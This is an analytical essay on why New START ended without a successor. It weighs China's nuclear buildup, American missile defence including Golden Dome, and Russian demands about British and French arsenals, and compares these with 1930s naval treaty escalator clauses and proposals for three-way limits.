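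Both men lead an organisation that campaigns for arms control, but the record supports them. Putin's offer covered only one year. The United States was probably about 120 warheads below the limit of 1,550, and China may have had about 34 deployed. China probably could not have done anything by February 2027 that would have required the United States to exceed the limit. The arrangement would also have been informal, so the administration could have abandoned it at any time, without the three months' notice that New START required.

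The American demand to include China depended more on who was president than on the size of China's arsenal. The first Trump administration insisted on it in 2020, when by Rubio's own figures China had only a little over 200 warheads. Biden dropped the demand the following year and extended the treaty, although China's arsenal had not shrunk.

China's growth can also be an argument for keeping limits on Russia. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the Obama administration, told the Senate in February 2026 that the United States should not want to face China's buildup while Russia is rapidly deploying stored warheads. She warned that Russia could move faster at first. SIPRI's figures imply that the United States has more to add in the longer run, with about 1,830 strategic warheads in storage compared with Russia's 810.

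The administration's defenders can reasonably answer that the decision was more about the 2030s than 2026. They argue that each temporary extension makes it politically harder to prepare a larger force, and that China has no reason to negotiate if the United States limits itself for nothing in return. Albertson also thinks Beijing will probably need to see that Washington can respond to its buildup before it decides to join negotiations, but he says such displays of strength can have only a limited effect without inducements. Kimball instead expects that if the United States increases its arsenal, Russia will do the same and China will build faster.

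Some American officials and strategists did want the freedom to deploy more warheads. DiNanno said in Geneva that the United States had "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president ordered it. SIPRI reports that American advocates of larger deployments are reacting to China, so their interest was largely a consequence of China's buildup rather than a separate cause. Larger deployments had not become policy when the treaty expired. The Biden administration had hinted at adding warheads but did not, and Trump added none in 2025. In June 2026 SIPRI still described an American increase as a possibility.

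Russia's conduct was a separate cause, and it might have been enough by itself to end the limits. Biden was much more favourable to arms control than Trump, but even Wright, a former Biden official, thought the United States should not have observed the limits without demanding the return of inspections. A new treaty would also have needed two-thirds of the Senate, and those votes would have been very difficult to win for an agreement with a government that had suspended the last one and was still fighting in Ukraine.

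China's buildup probably explains why the Trump administration would not accept even a temporary, informal ceiling, but it explains much less about why no new treaty was ready in February 2026. By then the United States and Russia had gone four years without regular talks on strategic weapons and almost six without inspections.

### From the expiry to the Shenzhen summit

Diplomacy did not revive after the treaty expired. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue with the United States on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

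Trump raised the matter again when Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, visited Washington in late September. He proposed a new agreement and called the old one imperfect. In October he told the broadcaster Newsmax that the United States was negotiating with both Russia and China about reducing nuclear weapons, but he gave no details. He also said China could match the American arsenal within five years. That would require China to add about 600 warheads a year, around thirty times SIPRI's estimate of what it added in 2025.

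On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their joint declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations to limit arsenals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

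In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (December 2026), Kimball called the summit a missed opportunity. The United States, Russia and China have shared a forum for such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on arms control. Kimball wrote that there were still no US negotiations with Russia or China, either separately or together.

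Trump's remarks that day suggest that the United States and China still disagree over who should cut first. He told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether the United States will give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. A cut of that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times as many as China has.

In his published remarks, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, as Chinese leaders usually do, but he did not repeat that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The omission, which the Arms Control Association noticed, may mean that China is becoming more flexible, or only that Xi, as the host, did not want to open the meeting with a demand.

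## Has missile defence kept blocking nuclear limits since 2002?

Since 2002 missile defence has hindered nuclear limits less directly than when it blocked START II. Russia signed New START six years after the first American interceptors went into service in Alaska, and it extended the treaty in 2021, when the United States had 44 interceptors. But Russia also developed weapons meant to get past American defences, and China enlarged its arsenal partly because it feared those defences. American officials then cited both developments when they let New START's limits lapse.

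### How New START left the question open

In July 2009 the American and Russian governments agreed that their next treaty would include a provision on the relationship between offensive and defensive arms, according to BASIC's *Full text of Joint Understanding for START follow-on released*. They dealt with it mostly in the treaty's preamble, where they acknowledged the relationship and agreed that "current strategic defensive arms do not undermine the viability and effectiveness" of either side's offensive weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called this a big win for the United States, because Russia accepted that the interceptors in Alaska and California did not threaten it. But Russia had agreed only about "current" defences, so it could still object to later ones.

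New START's ban on putting interceptors in missile launchers, or missiles in interceptor launchers, had little effect on the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the United States had never intended to convert launchers in this way. The two governments also agreed not to count missiles developed and tested solely to hit objects above the earth's surface (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*).

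Russia and the United States each set out their views on missile defence in statements dated 7 April 2010, the day before they signed New START. Russia declared that the treaty could be "effective and viable" only if the United States did not build up its missile defences in quality or quantity. It added that a build-up large enough to threaten Russia's strategic forces would be an extraordinary event, and so grounds for withdrawal. The United States took note of this and replied that its defences were not intended to affect the balance with Russia, but that it would continue to improve and deploy them against limited attacks.

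The United States did keep adding to its missile defences, but Russia never used its declared right to withdraw from New START. In February 2023 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) complained that the United States had been expanding these defences for years despite Russia's clear objections. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty later that month. But by then the two governments were in conflict over Ukraine, and Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. It probably would not have done so if it had thought American defences made 1,550 warheads too few.

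### What the United States built

After withdrawing the United States from the ABM Treaty, George W. Bush ordered a limited defence of the American homeland by 2004. The system began that year with five interceptors in Alaska, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. Bush planned 44. The Obama administration cut the plan to 30, then restored it in 2013 because of North Korea, and the Missile Defense Agency installed the 44th interceptor in November 2017. That is less than half of the ABM Treaty's limit of 100, but without the treaty the United States was free to defend the whole country and add as many interceptors as it liked.

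The interceptors have a mixed test record. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline* counts six failures in ten attempts since 2002, but it appears to leave out hits in 2017, 2019 and 2023. Including them would make the record about even. The Missile Defense Agency reports 92 hits in 112 attempts since 2001, but that total includes Patriot and other systems designed for shorter-range missiles.

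Some of the successful tests were also easier than a real attack would be. The Arms Control Association's *Anti-Missile System Destroys ICBM Target* quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, as saying that the 2017 target was slower than a North Korean missile flying to Los Angeles would be. In December 2023 the agency tested a way of engaging missiles sooner, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Tests GMD Ability to Engage More Rapidly*. Motor problems delayed a replacement interceptor by 18 months, and it is due for a flight test in 2029, according to Novelly (2026), *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*.

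If the United States fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead, it could stop about 11 warheads. If 15 per cent of 1,550 Russian warheads survived a first strike, that would be about 5 per cent of Russia's retaliation. China's force was much smaller. If 100 of its warheads could reach the continental United States in 2019 and 15 per cent survived, the same defence could stop 11 of the 15. These survival rates are illustrative, but they show why a defence that Russia could almost ignore might have worried China.

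Chinese planners may also count interceptors that the United States built for other purposes. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* that the navy could have 94 ships capable of missile defence by 2029. According to CSIS, the ships' Aegis system has shown some ability to defend the homeland, but it protects a much smaller area against ICBMs than the interceptors in Alaska do.

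### Russia's new weapons

In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons. He explicitly justified them as a way to overcome American missile defences, according to Devyatkin (2026), in *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START*. Three are especially relevant to missile defence. Avangard is a glide vehicle that is launched on an ICBM and can manoeuvre on its way to the target. Poseidon is an underwater drone meant for attacking coastal cities. Burevestnik, which NATO calls Skyfall, is a cruise missile with theoretically unlimited range.

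Putin had other reasons to say so, as the speech came less than three weeks before a presidential election. Russia's existing force could already overwhelm the United States' 44 interceptors, so the new weapons make more sense as insurance against defences the United States might build later. Poseidon and Burevestnik in particular would be odd investments if Russia expected its ballistic missiles to get through.

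Russia responded to American missile defences with different kinds of weapon rather than more deployed warheads. Between 2002 and 2018, the United States went from no homeland interceptors to 44, while the ceiling on Russia's deployed warheads fell from 2,200 under SORT to 1,550 under New START. Russia's force would have shrunk anyway because of its age and a lack of money, but Russia still chose to accept the lower limit. New START did not count some of the new weapons. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia was ready to include one of them, Avangard, under the treaty, but that two others, Poseidon and Burevestnik, did not fit its definitions.

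When an American official proposed adding Russia's new weapons to the treaty, Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general, replied that Russia would then bring up America's orbital drone. Russia had justified the new weapons as a response to unlimited American missile defence, and they had become another obstacle to agreeing on what a treaty should count.

### Why is China building up?

Analysts offer several explanations for China's build-up. Zhang emphasises China's fear of American strikes and missile defences. Similarly, Devyatkin thinks China wants to be sure it could retaliate despite improvements in both. A Russian International Affairs Council commentary describes the expansion as preparation for worse relations with the United States, while American officials suspect that China wants to use its missiles for coercion. Deep Cuts' fact sheet *After the New START treaty* says only that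 China's decision to expand set off the looming three-way race.

The United States had its first interceptors in place by 2004, but China began building its large silo fields only around 2020, which does not fit a quick reaction to missile defence. China could have been responding slowly, or to what it expected the United States to build next. Worsening relations with Washington explain the timing better. Golden Dome cannot have started the build-up, because Trump ordered it in January 2025.

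The size of the build-up also suggests that existing defences are only part of the cause. At a 15 per cent survival rate, China would need only about 73 extra warheads to offset 11 interceptions, and it has added roughly 330 since 2019. A planner who expected a future defence to stop 50 warheads would want about 333 extra. The close match with China's actual increase is a coincidence of the assumptions, but comparing the two calculations shows how much the number of extra warheads depends on the defence that Chinese planners expect.

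China's choice of silos suggests that it feared a first strike more than missile defence. Attacking the 320 new silos would take about 640 warheads, so they would be useful to China even if the United States had no interceptors. But the two fears are hard to separate, because a small defence threatens China mainly if a first strike has already destroyed most of its missiles. Missile defence probably contributed to the build-up up to 2025, but less than American strike forces and the general decline in relations did. It would deserve more weight if Beijing was already planning for a much larger American defence.

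### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, Trump widened the official aim of American missile defence. In an order published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), he wrote that since 2002 American policy had been only to stay ahead of "rogue-nation threats" and accidental or unauthorised launches. He told the Pentagon to plan a defence against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which would have to work against Russia and China.

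The plan called for interceptors in space that could hit missiles in their boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while their engines are burning. It also called for ways to destroy missiles before launch, and for defences "postured to defeat a countervalue attack", meaning one aimed at cities and industry instead of weapons. Russian or Chinese retaliation might well take that form. In the same order, Trump made it American policy to guarantee the United States' own ability to strike second.

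In 2025 Trump put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, raised this to $185 billion in March 2026 to speed up work in space. Independent estimates are much higher. CBO calculated in May 2026 that a system meeting the order's aims would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts the cost between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

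NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes Guetlein as saying that outside estimators "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out". But the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). CBO thought the gap between its cost estimate and the Pentagon's might mean that the Pentagon was planning a smaller system or expected other budgets to pay for part of it.

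The space interceptors account for most of CBO's figure. The agency assumed 7,800 in orbit. That many could engage only ten ICBMs launched at once, because only a few interceptors would be close enough to a launch site at any moment. Each would last about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 over two decades. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* gives the cost of this layer as $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at one time. A hit in the boost phase would destroy every warhead on a missile, which lowers the cost per warhead, but Russia or China could still add missiles for far less.

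According to Breaking Defense, CBO found that the whole system it analysed, including ground-based interceptors, could engage a small Russian or Chinese attack, but a full-scale one could overwhelm it. Moscow and Beijing still have reason to worry, because if an American first strike destroyed most of their missiles, their retaliation might be small enough for the system to engage.

The programme is still at an early stage. Its first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. In September 2026 Guetlein said the priority was defence against rogue-state attacks and "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The Pentagon plans to provide this defence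 by 2028, mainly by connecting existing systems, and to add newer technologies by 2035.

Money may be a bigger obstacle to Golden Dome than technology in the short term. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but for the 2027 budget year the Pentagon requested only $398 million through the normal process and hoped to get $17.1 billion through a separate, partisan bill. The Senate majority leader said in September that such a bill was unlikely. In November, Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion in regular funding and demanded an independent cost estimate (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). The programme's deputy director said she was not worried, although Guetlein had warned in August that it was in danger. A former defence official doubts that the programme will outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns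 Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

Russia and China objected long before any of this hardware existed. In May 2025 they jointly accused the United States of rejecting the "inseparable interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms. That wording is stronger than what the United States had accepted in New START's preamble. Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said Golden Dome undermined "the foundations of strategic stability".

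Yet Russia did not make cancelling Golden Dome a condition of keeping New START's limits. In September 2025, eight months after Trump ordered the system, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year. He said the arrangement would not be viable if the United States disrupted the balance of deterrence, and he mentioned preparations to put interceptors in space. Washington did not take up the offer. This condition would have put a longer agreement at greater risk, because the offered year would have ended in February 2027, about when the interceptors' flight tests are due to start.

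### Would Russia and China have built anyway?

American officials have long replied that their defences are too small to threaten Russia or China. Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defence, told senators in April 2026 that the existing system was designed to stop a small North Korean attack and had "very limited capability" against anything else. Before 2025 this was a good answer to Russia but a weaker one to China, which had far fewer missiles that could reach the United States. Trump's order made it less convincing to both countries.

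Berkowitz also argued that Russian and Chinese objections were insincere, because both countries were building defences of their own. He said they wanted to keep the United States open to coercion, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). Senator Angus King asked him why deterrence would not work against China when it had worked against the Soviet Union. Berkowitz answered that the United States now had several nuclear-armed rivals, and that stability "cannot be based on U.S. societal vulnerability to assured retaliation". He may be right that the objections are partly tactical, but Russia and China keep nuclear weapons largely to be able to retaliate, and an American official was saying that the United States should not have to remain vulnerable to that.

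Both countries would have modernised even without American missile defences. Russia had to replace ageing Soviet missiles, and China wanted more weapons that could reach the United States. These reasons explain the new missiles better than they explain Russia's Poseidon torpedo or why China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019.

Defences therefore do not always cause build-ups. Russia's deployed force shrank as American defences grew, while China's arsenal stayed small for more than a decade after the first interceptors and then expanded quickly. The risk is greatest when a state expects few of its weapons to survive a first strike and cannot tell how large the other side's defence will become. According to CBO, Russia and China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with their existing forces, but they might still add missiles to be sure of keeping that ability.

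### How missile defence and China's arsenal reinforce each other

American missile defences gave China one reason to build more warheads, and that buildup gave the United States a reason to reject limits that bound only itself and Russia. Woolf, for example, warned that an informal promise to stay within New START's limits might not serve American interests if it slowed the response to China. A larger American force would put more Chinese silos at risk, and both that threat and Golden Dome would give China reason to keep building.

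Missile defence explains only part of China's build-up, and that build-up was only one of the reasons New START had no successor.

Russia's new weapons had a similar effect without involving China. Putin justified them by pointing to American defences. In his 2025 order, Trump then cited the "next-generation delivery systems" of America's rivals as part of his case for a larger defence. A year later, American officials listed Russia's new weapons among their complaints about New START.

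North Korea, which was never a party to any of these treaties, also helped start this process. In 2013, its missiles led the Obama administration to restore the plan for 44 interceptors. Chinese planners had to take the extra interceptors into account, even though the United States was not aiming the expansion at China.

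## Which ceilings survived outside arsenals and missile defences, and how?

START II, the INF Treaty and New START all ended, so they cannot show how often ceilings survive the same pressures. The Soviet Union demanded for almost two decades that its treaties with the United States allow for British and French nuclear weapons, but it signed the INF Treaty without that allowance. Russia accepted New START in 2010 although the United States had missile defences and China was not a party. Both times, the outsiders' arsenals were small and the two parties had more weapons than they needed. In the 1930s, naval powers tried writing into their treaties a way to respond to outsiders. This kept one treaty going after Japan left, but mostly by raising the limit on battleship size to what the United States wanted to build.

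### British and French weapons in the Soviet–American talks

When the SALT talks began in 1969, the Soviet Union faced three nuclear powers in NATO but was negotiating with only one. To compensate for British and French weapons, it wanted either a higher limit for itself or a lower one for the United States. Schroeder (1987), in *Arms Control and British and French Nuclear Forces*, traces this demand through nearly all the negotiations that followed.

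In April 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, a paper on submarine missiles. The Soviet position credited NATO with up to 50 modern submarines and 800 launchers, of which 41 submarines and 656 launchers were American. That left Britain and France with nine submarines and 144 launchers, and those launchers equalled about 6 per cent of the number SALT I let the Soviet Union keep. The United States twice refused to endorse the claim but accepted a higher submarine limit for the Soviet Union than for itself. One analyst thought this was tacit compensation for the British and French submarines. Schroeder gives another reason, that new American submarine missiles would not be ready before the agreement expired and Washington wanted to hold back the Soviet programme until then.

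At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on an equal limit of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for SALT II. Brezhnev dropped the demand for compensation, and Ford stopped asking for cuts in the Soviet Union's heavy missiles. According to the journalist Strobe Talbott, whom Schroeder cites, the Soviets claimed that keeping those missiles was their compensation. Kissinger told reporters that the Soviets had received no compensation. Each government could describe the bargain to suit itself, which probably made it easier to accept.

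The demand was a much bigger obstacle in the INF talks, which began in 1981. The Soviet Union proposed that each side cut to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe, with 255 British and French weapons counted against NATO's share, which would have left the United States only 45. In December 1982 Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, offered to keep 162 missiles, one for each British and French missile. President Reagan refused to compensate the Soviet Union for British and French forces. Andropov then offered to match their warheads instead of their missiles. As Schroeder points out, this would have entitled the Soviet Union to build up whenever Britain and France did, and Britain was planning to increase its strategic warheads from 128 to 512.

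The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983 as American missiles arrived in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev later gave up, in stages, the demand that British and French forces be counted. Before his summit with Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev urged him to propose eliminating medium-range missiles in Europe and to leave British and French forces aside, according to a Hoover Press history. Gorbachev did so, but the summit failed over Reagan's missile defence programme. According to *Reykjavik and European Security*, Soviet spokesmen then said that a separate agreement on medium-range missiles would bring the demand back. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to a separate treaty without conditions on missile defence or the allied arsenals.

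The Soviet Union gave up little by making this concession. Of the 162 British and French missiles, 144 were on submarines, so a treaty on ground-launched missiles would not have covered them. The Soviet Union kept thousands of strategic warheads that could reach Britain and France, and it got rid of American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory. It also postponed the demand instead of abandoning it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, said that Britain and France would eventually have to join the disarmament process.

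### Russia's demand today

Russia is making the demand again. In October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia would talk to the United States about strategic weapons, but that the two countries could not ignore European arsenals, above all those of Britain and France, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). A month earlier, the Russian ambassador Grigory Berdennikov called a three-power format absolutely insufficient for discussing arms control (Lenta.ru, 2026).

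On 4 December Alexei Meshkov, a senator and former ambassador to France, told the news agency TASS that any new round of cuts must count the West's total arsenal. Vesti (2026), a state news outlet, quotes him as saying that the British and French arsenals grew while Russia and the United States were reducing theirs. That is wrong for the period since the Cold War as a whole, in which both the British and French arsenals shrank. But Britain raised its stockpile limit to 260 warheads in 2021, and according to an earlier Vesti report, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, accuses both countries of now building up without disclosing by how much.

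Russia's better argument is that deep cuts by two countries make everyone else's weapons matter more, even if the others build no more. Britain and France have roughly 500 warheads between them. That was a minor addition when each superpower had more than 20,000, but it now equals about 11 per cent of Russia's stockpile and nearly a third of New START's limit on deployed warheads.

However, Moscow has not made the demand an absolute condition. It signed New START without British or French participation, and Putin's 2025 offer to keep the treaty's limits for another year did not require it either. Russia would probably press harder for their participation in a longer treaty or one with a lower limit. It may also want concessions other than warhead limits. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia demands Britain stop shielding the rest of Europe*, relays a *Telegraph* report that Moscow wants a peace settlement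 in Ukraine to include Britain ending its nuclear protection of other European countries.

In 1983, President François Mitterrand said France would join nuclear arms limits only if the superpowers first reduced the gap between their arsenals and France's, corrected the imbalance in conventional forces in Europe, and stopped competing in anti-missile and anti-submarine weapons. China today also says that the largest powers must cut their arsenals first.

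### What made New START possible

In 2010 neither China's arsenal nor American missile defence was large enough to change how many warheads the two parties needed. The United States had about 30 interceptors against strategic missiles. Those 30 could have stopped about 3 per cent of Russia's retaliation, on the same assumptions that give about 5 per cent for today's 44.

China had about 240 warheads in 2010, or about 15 per cent of New START's limit. When the treaty expired in 2026, China had 620, or 40 per cent. These percentages exaggerate the threat, since most Chinese warheads are in storage, but they show how much the gap between China's arsenal and the limit had narrowed. The INF Treaty never had such a gap because its limit was zero, so even one Chinese missile could exceed it.

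Politics helped too. Devyatkin writes that Russia's 2008 war with Georgia nearly derailed US-Russian relations, prompting Presidents Obama and Medvedev to try a different approach. In September 2009, during the negotiations, Obama cancelled George W. Bush's plan for interceptors in Poland, though he replaced it with another European system. The two governments then left their disagreement about future defences unsettled.

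New START also gave the United States and Russia a regular way to handle disputes about compliance. Their experts met twice a year in a joint commission, and each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. But the commission and inspections gave neither country a way to adjust the limits if China's arsenal grew.

### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

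The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) is a mixed case. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in November 1990. It set equal limits on each alliance's weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals, including 20,000 tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft. Just over a year later, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved. The treaty survived because the Soviet successor states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves. The parties went on to destroy more than 50,000 weapons.

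NATO's enlargement was harder to accommodate. By 2004 six former Warsaw Pact countries had joined the alliance, although the treaty still counted their weapons in the eastern group. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which also joined in 2004, had never been parties to the treaty. They had almost no tanks or combat aircraft of their own, but Russia objected that their allies could station any number there, next to Russian territory.

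The parties had already negotiated a remedy. In 1999 they signed an adapted treaty that replaced the two group limits with national ones, restricted the total forces on each country's territory and allowed new countries to join. Russia ratified it in 2004. The NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised when it signed, so the adapted treaty never took effect.

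Putin proposed suspending the original treaty in April 2007, in a speech that also attacked American plans for missile defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic. The official reasons he gave in July included NATO's enlargement, the Baltic states' absence from the treaty, planned American deployments in Bulgaria and Romania, and the failure to ratify the adapted treaty, but not missile defence. Missile defence therefore seems to have added to Russia's grievances without being the legal ground for its decision.

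The suspension took effect that December. Russia and the NATO countries both had fewer weapons than the treaty allowed, so outside forces had not made the limits too low at the time. Russia was worried about where NATO might put forces later. The other parties kept observing the treaty among themselves for years, and Russia formally withdrew only in November 2023. The adapted treaty would have met Russia's complaint about the Baltic states if they had joined it, but the dispute over Georgia and Moldova kept it from taking effect.

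### The escalator clause of 1930

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in April 1930, included from the start a remedy in case outsiders built up their fleets. Part III limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept Part III, so they remained free to build such ships.

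Under Article 21, a party could exceed its limits if it decided that new construction by an outsider materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add, in which categories and why, but it did not need their consent. They could then make proportionate increases in the same categories, and all three had to consult.

In July 1936, Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000. This led the United States and Japan to claim larger allowances within seven weeks. The United States replied that it must "very reluctantly" do the same, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). The newspaper report *Old Naval Vessels* records that Japan said it would keep an extra 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines. The submarines alone put Japan about 30 per cent over its submarine limit,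 and it was not clear that Article 21 allowed them, because Britain had asked only for destroyers.

Britain soon stretched the clause as well. In December 1936 it wanted to keep five old cruisers that the treaty required it to scrap. Samuel Hoare, the minister responsible for the navy, cited the "deterioration of the general international situation", according to Hansard (1936), the record of Parliament. But Article 21 applied only in response to new construction by an outsider. The United States raised no objection, and Japan responded by keeping an old cruiser of its own, as its ambassador, Saito, informed Washington. This had little military effect, since the ships were old and the limits were due to expire that month. But it showed that the parties would not enforce the clause's conditions strictly.

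### The stricter clause of 1936

Japan left the next naval conference in January 1936 because Britain and the United States would not give it equal total tonnage. Britain, France and the United States went ahead without it and in March signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The treaty limited the size of individual ships and their guns, but not the size of navies. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The parties also had to give one another advance notice of what they were building.

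The treaty limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would automatically rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had not agreed to the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit rose.

For ships that outsiders built above the treaty's limits, Article 25 laid down a slower procedure than the 1930 clause:

1. A party that thought its security required a response had to notify the others, stating exactly how it would depart from the limits and why.
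2. The parties then had to consult, with the aim of keeping any departure as small as possible.
3. Three months after the first notice, each party could depart from the limits, subject to anything they had agreed in the meantime.

Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances but let a party depart only from the building plans it had announced for that year. Construction within the treaty's limits could not count as such a change, so a party could not use another party's permitted ships as an excuse to revise its own plans.

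### Did raising the battleship limit save the treaty?

In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building ships above the limits. On 12 February Japan declined to answer, as the British foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard (1938)). According to the newspaper report *Details Refused*, Japan complained that the question implied it was violating treaties it had not signed. It said it would first discuss limits on the total size of navies.

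The refusal created a legal problem, because Article 25 applied only if an outsider had authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, admitted in a telegram of 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Japan had done so (Hull 1938). To get around this, he argued in a later telegram that Japan's silence left the parties no alternative but to accept reports that it was building larger ships.

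The reports were correct. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. But according to the naval history site Navy General Board, the American navy had its own reasons to want larger ships and was already considering them by late 1937.

At first Hull wanted no new limit. In April the American ambassador, Kennedy, reported Britain's argument that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. Britain also had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union, and would have to tell them what it planned to build. France feared that without a limit, other European countries would build larger battleships and then perhaps larger ships of other kinds.

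In May Hull accepted a limit of 45,000 tons, with no increase in gun size, and called it the lowest the United States could accept. He wrote that the number came from a careful study of American needs, and that he had agreed to any limit largely because of British arguments (Hull, in reply to further British objections). The three governments signed the change on 30 June 1938. The new limit was higher than Britain had wanted, and the British government said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard). Germany accepted the new limit in a parallel agreement with Britain the same day. Italy joined in December (British treaty record for the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

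The procedure saved the rest of the treaty. After three months, Article 25 would have let the parties abandon the limits on aircraft carriers, cruisers and submarines too, but they changed only the maximum size of battleships. They also kept exchanging information about their plans. But the new battleship limit did nothing to restrain Japan, and it barely constrained the United States, which had chosen the number to fit the ships it wanted.

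The new limit lasted fourteen months. Britain suspended the treaty on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany (State Department, 1939). Germany had also been cheating. It had promised to respect the 35,000-ton limit when it began the battleship *Bismarck* in 1936, but the ship displaced more than 41,000 tons. A procedure for responding to outsiders could not make up for poor verification of what the participants were building.

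The three governments could agree on an increase because they were not preparing to fight one another. A larger American battleship did not threaten Britain or France. But any intercontinental missile that the United States added because of China could also reach Russia. A clause like Article 21 would entitle Russia to add missiles too, which could start a cycle of matching increases.

### Proposals for a third nuclear power

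Four kinds of agreement might deal with China's arsenal. Each removes one difficulty and leaves another.

| Proposal | What it would solve | What it would leave open | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeze by China, Russia, the US, Britain and France | None of the five could build while the others stood still | China's much smaller arsenal; missile defence | China; Americans who want more deployed warheads |
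| Unequal ceilings | Three countries could have limits without all seeking parity | The weaker country's wish to catch up | China |
| An equal limit on one class of weapon | China could join as an equal | Growth in other weapons | China, which refuses any limits at present |
| A US–Russian treaty with a review clause | Limits could resume without China | Increases that the other party then matches | The Trump administration; Russia, unless it covers Britain and France |

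Daryl Kimball proposes the freeze in the Arms Control Association's December 2026 editorial. The five countries would stop increasing their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to put more warheads on existing missiles. The United States and Russia would meanwhile negotiate a successor to New START. In June 1983 the Soviet parliament had already instructed its government to propose a freeze by the same five countries, according to Schroeder.

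A freeze would meet Russia's demand to include Britain and France, and it would stop China's build-up without requiring the United States to cut first. China would have the most to lose, because some 200 of its new silos would have to stay empty while the United States kept its much larger arsenal. Inspectors would also need to check those silos. Vesti reports that Trump raised the possibility of inspections in all three countries at the time of the Shenzhen summit, but China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear forces.

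Unequal ceilings would reflect the arsenals countries have. The 1930 naval treaty allowed Japan about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in destroyers and equal tonnage in submarines. Japan accepted those terms at the time, but by 1936 it would no longer accept a lower total. China, like Japan then, is growing stronger and would have to formally accept lower ceilings than two rivals. It might want limits on American missile defence in return, which the Trump administration would be unlikely to accept while building Golden Dome.

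An equal limit on one class of weapon would avoid that humiliation. The United States has about 450 silos for ICBMs, so China's 320 new ones bring it much closer to equality in silos than in warheads. Satellites can count silos, but not the warheads on each missile. A limit on silos could therefore let the number of warheads grow, as it did when SALT I froze launchers. Countries could also shift to mobile missiles and submarines. Russia would probably resist a limit on land-based missiles alone, because the United States keeps more of its force at sea. China ignored a similar proposal, the American and Russian appeal of 2007 to extend the INF ban to other countries.

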